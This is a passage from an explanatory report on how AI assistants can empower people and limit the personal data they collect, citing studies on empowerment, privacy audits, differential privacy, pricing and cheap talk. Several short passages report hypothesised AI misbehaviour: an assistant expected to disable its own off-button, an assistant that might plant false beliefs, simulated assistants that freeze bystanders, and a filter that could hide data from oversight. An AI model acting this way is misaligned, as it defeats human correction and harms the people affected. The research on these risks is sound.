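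$$-\log_2 \hat\pi(\ell\mid\text{text so far})<\eta,$$

and trains the assistant to write exactly that much. With η = 0.32, the continuation must have a probability of at least about 80%. Suppose the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.97, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3. The first three together have a probability of 0.83, and adding the fourth lowers it to 0.25, so the assistant learns to stop after three.

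The link to empowerment is that a person's next piece of text can't carry more information about the future than its own entropy:

$$I(\text{next text};\text{future})\le H(\text{next text}).$$

Typing predictable text therefore gives the programmer little influence, so the assistant can take it over. But text that is hard to predict, such as a variable's name, may also make no difference to what the program does, so the assistant will sometimes stop unnecessarily.

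Ellis and colleagues trained the assistants on solutions to 4,138 programming problems and tested them on 554 others. Language models played the programmer, both in writing the training solutions and in accepting or rejecting suggestions during the test. The baselines were the original assistant models, the same models limited to short suggestions, and models trained to write a fixed or random number of words or word fragments. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

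| Assistant model | Simulated programmer | Empowerment method | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.6 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.0 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | 28.2 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | 21.8 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.3 70B | 24.9 | 17.4 |

The method came first in all six cases, though its lead in the fifth was about the size of the standard error. The baselines didn't include a simulated programmer working alone, so we can tell from the results which assistant was best but not how much any of them helped.

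Eighteen people then tried to solve one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. Neither they nor the researchers knew which assistant was which. The baseline was an untrained model limited to about 20 words or word fragments per suggestion. For this study, Ellis and colleagues raised η to 4 after a pilot, so the other assistant could continue until the probability of its text fell to about 6%.

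| | Empowerment method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

All the differences in preference, acceptance and deletion were statistically significant. But people rejected more than 90% of suggestions from both assistants, and some of the preference may reflect fewer and shorter interruptions. People's preferences are also weak evidence of what empowers them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, warns that optimising for short-term satisfaction may undermine people's long-term empowerment, though it uses "empowerment" in a broader sense.

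### When more options don't help

Empowerment counts influence over things nobody cares about. In a lift that serves four floors, the buttons give a passenger 2 bits of empowerment. A panel that sets the lights to any of 1,024 colours gives 10 bits, so an assistant that maximizes empowerment and can install only one of them would choose the lights. If the lift were rewired so that each button led to a different wrong floor, the buttons would still give 2 bits, but a passenger who trusted the labels would always go to the wrong floor.

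Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that both kinds of failure can occur, and that the ability to reach goals nevertheless guarantees some empowerment:

$$B(s)\le I(G;\xi\mid s)\le I(A\to\xi\mid s)\le\mathcal{E}(s).$$

B, the first term in the chain, rises with the person's ability to attain the goals they might have. The second term, "goal revelation", is how much the course of events ξ reveals about the person's goal G. The third is how much the person's actions actually influence events. Any term can be large while the one to its left is zero, so an assistant that wants people to reach their goals should aim at B rather than at empowerment.

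Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure of this kind. For each goal g that a person might have, let $C_g$ be the probability that they would attain it if they tried, with a discount for delay. The person's power is

$$I_h=\log_2\sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta},$$

where ζ is greater than 1, so that a few reliable options count for more than many unreliable ones. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2.

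This measure can fall when a menu gets too long. Suppose each option serves a different goal, and the person's mistakes follow the exponential formula with β = 2:

| Options | Chance of choosing the intended one | Empowerment (bits) | Heitzig and Potham's measure (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 60% | 2.58 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 28% | 4.32 | 0.65 |

The best length is about $(e^\beta-1)/(\zeta-1)$, or six options here. An assistant that maximises empowerment would keep adding more.

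People also have good reasons to give up options. Myers and colleagues point out that having a child limits a family's choice of holiday destinations, but an assistant shouldn't discourage anyone from having children. Heitzig and Potham's assistant may hesitate before an irreversible step and ask for confirmation, but it eventually obeys, because otherwise the person could never attain a goal that requires that step. In their example, a person gives or confirms the wrong order 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. Asking for confirmation once raises the discounted chance of success from 0.89 to 0.96, and asking a second time lowers it slightly.

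This reply is only partly reassuring. Heitzig and Potham derive their assistant's behaviour from small models and have not tested it with people. They also expect that in most cases it would disable a button that would destroy it, since its destruction would permanently end its help. They think it might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped those people reach their goals.

### What happens to other people

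Helping one person can take control away from someone else. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies this in simulated grids with an assistant, a user and a bystander. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a goal. They don't compete, and can even stand on the same goal square. The assistant doesn't know their goals and tries only to increase the user's control.

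Yang and colleagues tried four measures of control, including empowerment and Du and colleagues' substitute for it, and gave the assistant four sets of abilities. It could push and pull nearby boxes, only push them, move any box from a distance, or move any box and freeze the bystander for four steps. In the example grid for each set of abilities, all four measures led the assistant to reduce the bystander's control.

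In the first grid, the assistant freed the user by pushing a box into a hallway, where it blocked the bystander. Stepping aside would have helped the user just as much. In the last grid, the assistant learned to freeze the bystander more and more often, presumably because a moving bystander could get in the user's way.

Yang and colleagues then moved the goals and the keys needed to enter them, which gave 110 versions of the first grid. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. But the researchers had designed this grid with a narrow hallway and a trapped user, so the result is weak evidence about how common the problem is.

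Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which an assistant leaves the bystander with less control than a reference assistant would. Some moves, such as blocking a hallway, can increase the user's empowerment at the bystander's expense. Suppose the assistant makes on average at least n more of these moves than the reference assistant, with later moves counting for less, and each reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least δ. If everything else it does differently gives back at most ε, the bystander loses overall whenever nδ > ε. For example, three extra moves that each take 0.5 bits outweigh any accidental benefits of less than 1.5 bits. The theorem doesn't predict how often an assistant will make such moves.

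One remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 problem layouts and had no significant effect on it in the rest. But the user earned significantly less than with an assistant that helped only them.

A sum also doesn't care how control is distributed. It treats 2 bits each for two people like 4 bits for one and none for the other. Heitzig and Potham instead combine people's power as

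$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

where a larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. With ξ = 1, the equal split scores 1 and the unequal one about −0.09. This would stop an assistant from trading away a bystander's last options for a small gain to the user, but the assistant would have to know who the bystanders are and what they can do.

### What the assistant still has to know

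None of these methods needs to know what a particular person wants at the moment, or how likely that person's various goals are. They still use other information about people:

| Method | Information about people that it uses |
|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | What the person can do and what each action leads to |
| Myers and colleagues | Records of the person's actions and of what followed |
| Ellis and colleagues | Examples of finished programs, and the code typed so far |
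| Heitzig and Potham | A list of possible goals, and how people act when they pursue each one |

Much of this is general knowledge that an assistant can have before it meets anyone. Ellis and colleagues' method needs no information about an individual programmer apart from the code on the screen, and Heitzig and Potham expect statistical data about human goals to be mostly enough for their list. But helping without the goal is sometimes hard to separate from inferring it. Ellis and colleagues still instruct their assistant to infer what code the person wants next.

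An assistant that empowers someone also makes that person's goal easier to discover. Suppose a person has one of eight equally likely, mutually exclusive goals and achieves it 90% of the time. The inequality behind Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' first bound implies that the outcome reveals at least 2.25 of the 3 bits needed to identify the goal. The assistant doesn't need to know the goal in advance, but anyone who keeps a record of what the person did can usually work it out.

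## How far can an assistant reduce the personal information it collects, keeps and reveals?

An assistant that needs to know little about a person can ask for less, store less and pass less on. The design problem is to reveal as little as possible about the person while limiting how much help they lose. Suppose the person's phone knows everything about them, X, and sends the assistant a signal Y. The phone should choose the probability of each signal so as to solve

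$$\min_{P(y\mid x)} I(X;Y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[\text{lost help}]\le D.$$

Here I(X;Y) is the mutual information, the average number of bits the signal reveals, and D is the largest acceptable loss. Unlike sufficient summaries for teams, which allow no loss, this problem lets a designer accept less help in exchange for more privacy.

### The least information for a given error rate

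In the kettle example, the assistant does the same thing for tea, coffee and soup, so the phone only needs to signal something about whether the person wants salad. Let D be the share of cases in which the assistant does the wrong thing. For D up to 1/4, the least information it needs is

$$R(D)=h(\tfrac14)-h(D),$$

where h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability p. The first term, 0.81 bits, is the uncertainty about salad before the signal. The second is the most uncertainty that can remain afterwards. To see why, imagine an observer who sees the assistant's action and then learns whether it was a mistake. The observer can now work out whether the person wanted salad. The action alone therefore leaves no more uncertainty than the question "Was that a mistake?", which carries at most h(D) bits.

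| Error rate | Bits needed | Useful help if the person wants salad | Useful help otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.81 | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.73 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 5% | 0.52 | 84% | 98.5% |
| 10% | 0.34 | 68% | 97.5% |
| 25% | 0 | 0% | 100% |

The assistant can achieve an error rate of 25% with no information by always boiling the kettle. The last few errors take the most information to remove. Cutting the rate from 25% to 10% takes 0.34 bits, and cutting it from 10% to zero takes another 0.47 bits.

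The errors fall mostly on people with the less common wish. At an overall error rate of 10%, someone who wants salad gets no useful help about a third of the time. A designer who finds this unfair can limit the error rate to 10% for each group, which raises the minimum information the assistant needs from 0.34 to 0.41 bits.

### When the necessary fact is the sensitive one

Bits measure how much information a signal reveals, but not how much harm it could do. A cook may need to know only whether a guest has a nut allergy, but that may be the one thing the guest would rather not discuss. An average can also hide how much a few people reveal. If 2% of guests have a nut allergy, the answer carries 0.14 bits on average, but a guest who answers "yes" reveals 5.6 bits because that answer is unlikely.

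The assistant's action may also reveal the fact to others. If an assistant orders wine for everyone but one person at a work dinner, colleagues may guess that this person is pregnant. In the kettle example, anyone who sees an error-free assistant washing lettuce knows what the person wants, however securely the assistant stores its data.

An assistant can sometimes avoid revealing personal information by doing the same thing for everybody. If it plans a meal without nuts for all the guests, the menu doesn't show who has the allergy, or whether anyone does. The other guests have to go without nuts, which is a small loss, but the same approach could deprive people of much more in other situations.

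### Data minimisation, contextual integrity and differential privacy

Data minimisation is the principle of collecting and using only the personal information that a purpose requires. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) cites Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, as the principle's legal basis. Minimisation protects people because data that nobody holds can't be leaked or misused, but it doesn't determine who else may receive the data that a task requires.

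Contextual integrity, which Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, is a theory of whether a flow of information fits its setting. It describes a flow by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions under which the sender passes it on. Telling a cook about a guest's allergy fits the setting of a dinner, but telling the guest's employer the same fact doesn't.

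Differential privacy limits how much the output of a calculation can reveal about any one record in the data. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, give the standard definition. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set O of possible outputs, a randomised calculation M must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(D)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in O]+\delta.$$

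A smaller ε gives more privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, changing one record can make an output at most about 2.7 times as likely. This protects people from anyone who sees the output, but the organisation that runs the calculation may still hold every record.

Differential privacy works better for statistics about many people than for one assistant's knowledge of one person. If the phone sends the kitchen assistant a differentially private signal about salad, with δ = 0, the signal can multiply the odds of salad by at most $e^\varepsilon$. The odds start at 1 to 3, so if ε is at most ln 3 (about 1.1), the kettle remains at least as good a choice after any signal, and the signal doesn't help the assistant choose.

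Different measures of privacy can also rank the same signals differently. Among signals with 10% errors overall, the one that reveals the fewest bits leads the assistant to wash lettuce 67.5% of the time for someone who wants salad and 2.5% of the time for anyone else. The first figure is 27 times the second, so ε is ln 27, or about 3.3. The signal with 10% errors in each group reveals slightly more bits on average, but its ε is only ln 9, or about 2.2.

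### Testing the rules on AI agents

In *AgentPrivArena*, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared data minimisation and contextual integrity as rules for AI agents. They gave five agents 389 tasks involving fictional emails, chats, calendars and other records. In the audited versions, a second AI model listed the facts that the agent had read and checked each outgoing message. The second model could let a fact through, replace it with something vaguer or block it. Three other models judged whether the final message leaked anything.

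| Safeguard | Tasks with a leak | Helpfulness (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 2.60 |
| General instruction to respect privacy | 43.0% | 2.64 |
| Audit: does this identify someone else? | 26.5% | 2.55 |
| Audit: does the task require this fact? | 19.7% | 2.59 |
| Audit: does this flow fit its setting? | 17.8% | 2.59 |

Enforcing a rule mattered more than whether the rule was based on minimisation or contextual integrity. When Wang and Zhang told the agents the same three rules without enforcing them, leaks fell to about 41% on average. With the audit, average helpfulness hardly changed, though in one task the second model made a message so vague that it no longer answered the question.

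The contextual integrity audit limited what the agents revealed much more than what they collected. With the audit, 74% of the protected facts still reached the agents, compared with 79% without it. The auditing model also missed about 30% of the protected facts that the agents had read, so it could not stop the agents from sending them. *PrivacySkills* (2026) tests the earlier step, whether agents avoid looking at personal data they don't need.

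### How much can a prompt leave out?

People often put personal details into a prompt because they expect a better answer. Zhou and colleagues measured how many of these details the model needs. Their method can keep each detail, make it vaguer or replace it with a placeholder.

Suppose someone asks for a packing list for a weekend in Chicago with their daughter Emma, who is six. The method first tests each detail separately. If removing "Chicago" and replacing it with "a city in the U.S." both make the list worse, the method keeps "Chicago". It then hides the other details as far as possible and checks the list again. If the list isn't good enough, it makes one detail slightly more specific, for instance by changing a placeholder for Emma's age to "a young child". It tries the more private versions first and stops at the first one that works.

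Zhou and colleagues trained a small model to rank the versions by privacy. It agreed with human judgments 71% of the time overall and 89% of the time when people largely agreed with one another. For everyday requests, the method put the hidden details back into the new answer, and another model then judged whether that answer was as good as the original. For medical and legal questions with a fixed answer, the model answering them had to be correct five times in a row.

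The table shows, in rounded figures, what the method could do with the personal details in 315 everyday requests and 218 medical and legal questions:

| Model that answers | Everyday: kept | Everyday: made vaguer | Everyday: removed | Medical and legal: kept | Medical and legal: removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% | 9% | 86% | 1% | 97% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8% | 10% | 83% | 1% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 11% | 10% | 80% | 7% | 91% |
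| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12% | 11% | 78% | 10% | 80% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 12% | 13% | 75% | 2% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14% | 11% | 75% | 1% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18% | 12% | 70% | 4% | 92% |
| EXAONE Deep 32B | 22% | 17% | 60% | 15% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 70% | 11% | 19% | 56% | 32% |

More capable models generally needed fewer details. The medical and legal results may be too optimistic, because Zhou and colleagues used only questions that all nine models could reliably answer in full. When two other models tried to guess the hidden details from the remaining text, they recovered 3–8% of the removed details, depending on the dataset, and 6–15% of those the method had made vaguer.

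Models were poor at predicting which information they needed. When Zhou and colleagues asked them to choose directly what to hide, they usually revealed more than the search had found necessary for GPT-5. They tended to make details vaguer when they could have removed them.

This is a serious practical problem because the search doesn't protect anyone. For everyday requests, it compares each new answer with the answer to the full prompt, so the model has already seen everything. To protect people, a program on their own device would have to predict what to hide before sending the prompt. *Minim* (2026) describes such a local filter for what an agent observes, and warns that people could misuse it to hide information from oversight.

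### Telling other services less

An agent also passes personal information to the services it uses. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks about the weather near their oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering. The agent sends the cancer centre's full name and address to a weather service, which needs only the city.

Li and Xu gave 20 everyday tasks to three older models, and 81–88% of the models' requests to other services contained unnecessary sensitive information. With explicit privacy instructions, the share fell to 36% for GPT-4o and 50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only to 76% for Llama 3.3.

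Their program therefore rewrites each request before the agent sends it. It can remove a detail, make it less specific, shorten it or substitute an invented value. The program measures the privacy cost of a request as

$$\sum_j S_j\,E\,N_j,$$

where $S_j$ is the sensitivity of detail j on a scale from 1 to 4, and E is higher for recipients that deserve less trust. $N_j$ is 1 if the service doesn't need the detail and 0 if it does. In the weather example, the name of the cancer centre counts 4, and the street address and postcode count 3 each, for a total of 10. Replacing all of this with "New York, NY" reduces the cost to 0.

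The program reduced this score by 81–92% in 307 requests from three models. However, the score covers only what the program detects, and the basic version missed more than half of direct identifiers such as phone numbers. The rewritten requests always had a valid form but didn't always produce a useful result. In a test with simulated services, 16 of 20 tasks still worked as well as before. The other four were map requests from which the program had removed addresses that the service needed. For example, a map service needs the address of an addiction clinic to give directions there, even though that address is sensitive.

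### People draw the line in different places

Whether a disclosure is acceptable also depends on the person. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CIDER*, asked 169 people about 60 situations in which someone breaks the usual norms by sharing sensitive information. For each situation, participants judged nine versions of the message, which combined three levels of detail with three levels of identifiability. They accepted 74% of the vaguest anonymous messages but 29% of the most detailed ones that identified the person.

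Guo and colleagues then asked AI models to predict these decisions, giving them the participant's answers for up to six other situations. Guessing would be right about half the time. With six situations, GPT-5.4 was right 72.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 72.0%. Across the 12 models tested, these answers raised accuracy by up to 11 percentage points. But most models improved unevenly, and some became better at recognising what a person would accept but worse at recognising what they would reject, or the reverse.

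*Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users' Privacy Preferences* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating privacy as an assistance game, in which the assistant doesn't know at first how someone weighs usefulness against privacy and learns this from their choices. But a record of those choices is also personal data. For example, nine answers in each of six situations make a record of 54 judgments about what someone would tell others. An assistant can avoid collecting much of this data by sharing the vaguest anonymous version that still serves the purpose, and asking when that isn't enough. However, participants rejected about a quarter of the vaguest anonymous messages, so this rule would share more than some people want.

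### Keeping less, and keeping it on the device

An assistant can learn someone's habits by keeping counts instead of a record of each day. Suppose it is estimating how often a person has salad for lunch. If the chance of salad is 1/4 each day, a daily record of whether the person had salad contains about 81 bits after 100 lunches. If the days are independent and the chance never changes, the count "28 salads in 100 days" is just as good for estimating that chance and takes at most 6.7 bits. If the person's habits vary by day of the week, the assistant needs seven counts.

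An assistant can also learn what people generally want before it meets anyone, then learn the rest on each person's device. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* with an assistant that offers help unprompted. They used language models to simulate a week in the lives of 1,000 invented people. The assistant learned from these simulations how people express preferences about things such as when to interrupt, how much to do without asking and how to phrase a message.

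The assistant then adapts to its actual user through simple feedback. A small program on the device adjusts the language model's internal signals while it runs, a technique called activation steering, so the model doesn't need retraining. In simulations, this did about as well as a standard training method that uses human feedback. In a study with 34 people, participants more often preferred the personalised assistant's responses, and reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as it adapted over several sessions.

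With this approach, the company doesn't need a log of real users for the first stage or the individual's feedback for the second. But simulated people may lack preferences that real people have. The device also still builds a profile of its owner, and someone who gains access to the device may be able to learn from that profile.

### Learning from many people with differential privacy

Companies also train assistants on real people's choices between pairs of answers. These choices can reveal political views or other sensitive attributes. Jiang and colleagues protect the choice but treat the prompt and both answers as public.

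Jiang and colleagues' method relies on a property of direct preference optimisation, a common technique for training a model on people's choices between answers. If a person had preferred the other answer, the resulting change to the model would differ along only one direction, which depends on the text and not on the choice. The method therefore adds random noise only along this direction, in a way that averages out over many examples. The standard method for differentially private training adds noise in all of a language model's billions of directions.

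The following table shows how often the trained models gave a higher score to the answer that people preferred. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | No privacy protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 56.9% | 59.8% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 59.4% | 63.6% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.1% | 64.9% | 66.2% |

Privacy lowers accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points at ε = 1 and by 5 to 6 at ε = 0.5. The standard method did much worse. With Qwen2.5, it reached only 55% accuracy at ε = 16, where one choice could make some outputs almost nine million times as likely.

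The guarantee covers one choice at a time. For someone who contributed 20 choices, each at ε = 0.5, the combined guarantee weakens to ε = 10. The guarantee also doesn't cover the text of the prompt, which may reveal more than the choice.

*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) protects the prompt and answers as well. In its example, a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area asks about treatment for early-onset Parkinson's disease. The prompt contains no name, but its details might still identify the person.

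Cho and Sun use the private data only to train a model that scores answers. A public language model then writes several answers, and the scoring model picks the best. This step uses no more of the privacy budget, because it doesn't touch the original data again. Their scoring model ranked 58.9% of test pairs correctly at ε = 0.5 and 59.7% at ε = 2. Two methods that used private data to train the language model itself reached 52–53%.

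They also prove how the cost of privacy depends on the amount of data. With n comparisons and d features in the scoring model, the shortfall from the best result is at most about

$$\frac{d}{n}+\frac{d}{n^2\varepsilon^2},$$

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The second term is the cost of privacy. With ten times as much data, the first term falls to a tenth and the second to a hundredth. Halving ε makes the second term four times as large. Strong privacy is therefore much cheaper for a company with millions of comparisons than for one with a few hundred.

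### What current assistants collect

Differentially private training doesn't limit what a company collects. Under OpenAI's *Privacy Policy* (2026), the company collects information about the features people use, the content they engage with and the people they interact with, as well as their device, country and time zone. ChatGPT users can also connect other accounts. OpenAI's *Health privacy policy* describes a feature that lets some users link ChatGPT to medical providers, Apple Health and Android Health Connect.

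When someone connects Gmail, Google Calendar or Google Drive, ChatGPT may keep a synced, indexed copy of the content, according to OpenAI help text quoted in Digital Applied (2026). According to another OpenAI help page, ChatGPT can use connected information to suggest prompts before the person asks for anything and, if memory is on, may create new memories where the settings and source permit.

The *Google App for ChatGPT Data Controls FAQ* rules out using data directly from connected Google apps to train OpenAI's general models or target advertisements. But it makes exceptions for conversations that users submit as feedback, data they copy or upload themselves, and data that appears in ChatGPT's response. The last exception could cover a lot, since an assistant that answers questions about email will often repeat what the emails say.

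These practices are far from the minimum that Zhou and colleagues found for single prompts, but the two are hard to compare because a prompt has one purpose and a general assistant may have to help with anything. If the assistant's purpose is to provide "more relevant and useful information", as OpenAI puts it, almost any email might be necessary. Data minimisation therefore restricts an assistant very little unless someone defines its purpose narrowly.

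The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report on AI agents in January 2026, although Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* notes that it isn't formal guidance. According to the summary in Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026), organisations might set the purposes for using data too broadly or give agents unrestricted access to it, and personal assistants could concentrate a great deal of personal information in one place. NAVEX's *ICO report agentic AI opportunities and risks* quotes the ICO as saying that an organisation needs "a justifiable reason" for an agent to access and use information. Mondaq's *ICO Tech Futures report* advises organisations to design systems so that an agent can access only the data necessary for defined tasks. The ICO is also developing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to its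 *Next steps*.

Following such advice is harder with agents than with ordinary software. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists three difficulties. A request in everyday language doesn't specify which data it requires, irrelevant data can get into the agent's reasoning, and a designer has to set the agent's permissions before anyone knows exactly what it will need. Routine consent screens make things worse, because people click "accept" and allow more collection than the task requires.

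An assistant could search a mailbox only when a task calls for it, extract only what it needs, such as a flight confirmation, and delete its copy afterwards. It would then have to give up most unrequested suggestions, since it can't remind someone about a flight it has never read about. How much access an assistant needs therefore depends heavily on whether people want it to act before they ask.

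The owner of a mailbox also can't decide alone what an assistant may do with its contents, because they include other people's information. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* asks what happens to data about a user's family or employer when an agent reads the user's email. Someone who writes to a friend about a pregnancy has chosen to tell the friend, but not the friend's assistant or the company that runs it.

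## When can an assistant's knowledge of people work against them?

An assistant that reads someone's email may work for a shop, or pursue something slightly different from what that person wants. The person can then lose because the assistant understands them better, even if it makes no mistakes. Free information cannot hurt a team, because its members share one payoff.

### What a buyer loses when the seller knows more

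Suppose a selling agent offers an item that costs it nothing to supply. The buyer is equally likely to value the item at 12 or 20, and buys it if the price is no higher than that value. If the agent can't tell which kind of buyer it faces, it should charge 12. It then always makes a sale and earns 12, whereas a price of 20 would earn 10 on average. The buyer gains either 0 or 8, which is 4 on average. An agent that can tell the buyers apart charges each of them their full value, so it earns 16 on average and the buyer gains nothing.

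The buyer gets the item in every case, so the agent's knowledge creates no extra value and moves 4 from the buyer to the seller. The agent could ignore what it knows, but it has no reason to.

A buyer can also gain when the seller learns a little. Suppose the higher value is 30 instead of 20. An agent that can't tell the buyers apart now charges 30, because this earns 15 on average, while charging 12 earns only 12. The buyer gains nothing and goes without the item if they value it at 12.

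Now suppose the agent gets a rough signal that is "low" for everyone who values the item at 12 and for two-thirds of those who value it at 30. After "low", there is a 40% chance that the buyer would pay 30, so prices of 12 and 30 both earn 12 on average. If the agent then charges 12, the buyer's average gain rises from 0 to 6. With exact knowledge, the agent would charge everyone their full value, and the buyer's gain would fall back to 0.

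A shopper may reveal what they would pay without mentioning money. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had a language model buy wireless headphones from a selling agent. In one version, the buying agent received a description of the consumer, such as "a consultant who takes long flights and wants a reliable premium product". In the other, it received a budget between $50 and $500 and an instruction to keep it secret. Another model then read the conversation and estimated the most the consumer would pay.

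| What the buying agent received | Rise in the estimate per extra dollar | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the consumer | $1.00 | $48 |
| A secret budget | $0.21 | $92 |

Removing every mention of the consumer's job, lifestyle or finances from the conversations only reduced the first figure to $0.93. The questions the agent asked and the way it weighed prices were enough to reveal what the consumer would pay. Simply telling the agent to keep something secret doesn't prevent this, because no single statement reveals the information.

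However, the consumers in this experiment were fictional, and the "true" figure was the price level Alavi and Nozari had in mind when they wrote each description. The model's estimates may be close only because they reflect the same assumptions about what a consultant would spend. Real consultants' spending probably varies more, which would make the estimates less accurate.

Some US cities now restrict this kind of pricing. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) reports that New York's city council voted 44–5 in November to stop businesses from using personal data to charge people different amounts for the same product. Seattle adopted a similar ban in October. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, has said it can't ban personalised prices under its current authority. It does plan to act against companies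 that don't disclose them, according to TechSpot's *The FTC is cracking down on companies* (2026).

### What can a person credibly tell an assistant with different aims?

A difference in aims also limits what a person can usefully say. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies an informed sender who reports to a receiver, who then chooses an action that affects them both.

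For example, suppose a company's assistant decides how many hours an employee may spend on a task. The task needs x hours, and x is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. Only the employee knows x. The assistant aims to allow exactly x hours, but the employee wants 5 more. Each loses the square of the difference between the hours allowed and their own ideal. On a scale from 0 to 1, their ideals differ by b = 0.05.

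If the assistant believed every report, an employee who needs 40 hours would say 45. If the assistant expected this and subtracted 5, the employee would do better to say 50. An exact report therefore can't be credible, but a vaguer one can:

| Message | Hours the task needs | Hours the assistant allows |
|---|---|---|
| "Short" | 0 to 13.3 | 6.7 |
| "Medium" | 13.3 to 46.7 | 30 |
| "Long" | 46.7 to 100 | 73.3 |

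An employee who needs 12 hours would like 17. This is closer to 6.7 than to 30, so they have no reason to exaggerate.

At the boundary between two messages, the employee must be equally happy with either. Their ideal there, which is b above the boundary, must therefore lie halfway between the two amounts that the assistant would allow. The assistant allows the midpoint of each range, so if the ranges have lengths $\ell_j$ and $\ell_{j+1}$, this condition becomes

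$$\ell_{j+1}=\ell_j+4b.$$

Each range must be 20 hours longer than the one before. Three ranges fit into 100 hours if the first is 13.3 hours long. Four ranges would need more than 120 hours (0 + 20 + 40 + 60), so at most three distinct messages can be credible.

In general, a difference of b allows N messages only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. A difference of 0.01 allows up to seven messages, and a difference of 0.12 allows up to two. At 0.25 or more, the employee can't credibly tell the assistant anything. Even when informative messages are possible, the employee has no reason to send them if the assistant ignores all messages.

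The three messages carry about 1.4 bits and reduce the assistant's typical (root-mean-square) error from 28.9 hours to 12.6. The employee typically ends up 13.6 hours from their own ideal. If the assistant knew x exactly and allowed that many hours, the employee would always be within 5 hours of it. The employee would therefore benefit if they could promise to report honestly, but the assistant can't rely on such a promise.

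Crawford and Sobel prove that credible communication also takes the form of ranges under much more general assumptions. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the proof of one theorem but gave a correct proof that the theorem holds.

The model assumes that messages carry no penalty or reward of their own, that the assistant can't check them, and that both sides know how far their aims differ. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) explains how other assumptions change the result. For instance, more outcomes become possible if the assistant can bind itself to a rule in advance. If it promises to allow whatever the employee asks for, up to 95 hours, its typical error falls to 4.8 hours and most employees get exactly what they want. An employee who asks for 45 hours reveals that the task needs 40, but can do so safely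 because the assistant has promised not to subtract the other 5.

Small differences in aims may also do no harm if the possible needs are far apart. Suppose a task can take only 0, 25, 50 or 75 hours. An employee who wants 5 extra hours would have to exaggerate by 25, which would put them 20 hours past their ideal, so they report honestly. If they wanted 18.75 extra hours, exaggerating by 25 would put them only 6.25 past their ideal, and full honesty would no longer be credible. An assistant that chooses between a few very different options, such as boiling a kettle and washing lettuce, can therefore tolerate a small difference in aims better than one that sets an exact amount.

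In practice, senders often reveal more than the theory predicts. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, gave language models the sender's role and told them how their aims differed from the receiver's. With a bias of b = 0.12, the models revealed about 4.5 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium allows. They usually reported the true number plus their own bias, which a receiver can subtract. Telling them to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. Hasani Balyani and colleagues also cite laboratory studies in which people often revealed more than predicted.

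This frankness helps both sides if the receiver uses the information well, but it offers little protection against a receiver that doesn't. The models in this experiment were advising someone, not representing them. If they are equally frank when negotiating for a user, they may reveal information the user would have kept vague.

### When aims agree but the assistant hides something

An assistant that fully shares a person's aims may still have reasons to limit what that person sees. Emmons and colleagues say that an assistant interferes with observation when it gives the person less information than it could have given through an otherwise equivalent action. They identify three reasons for doing so, each of which depends on how the person behaves:

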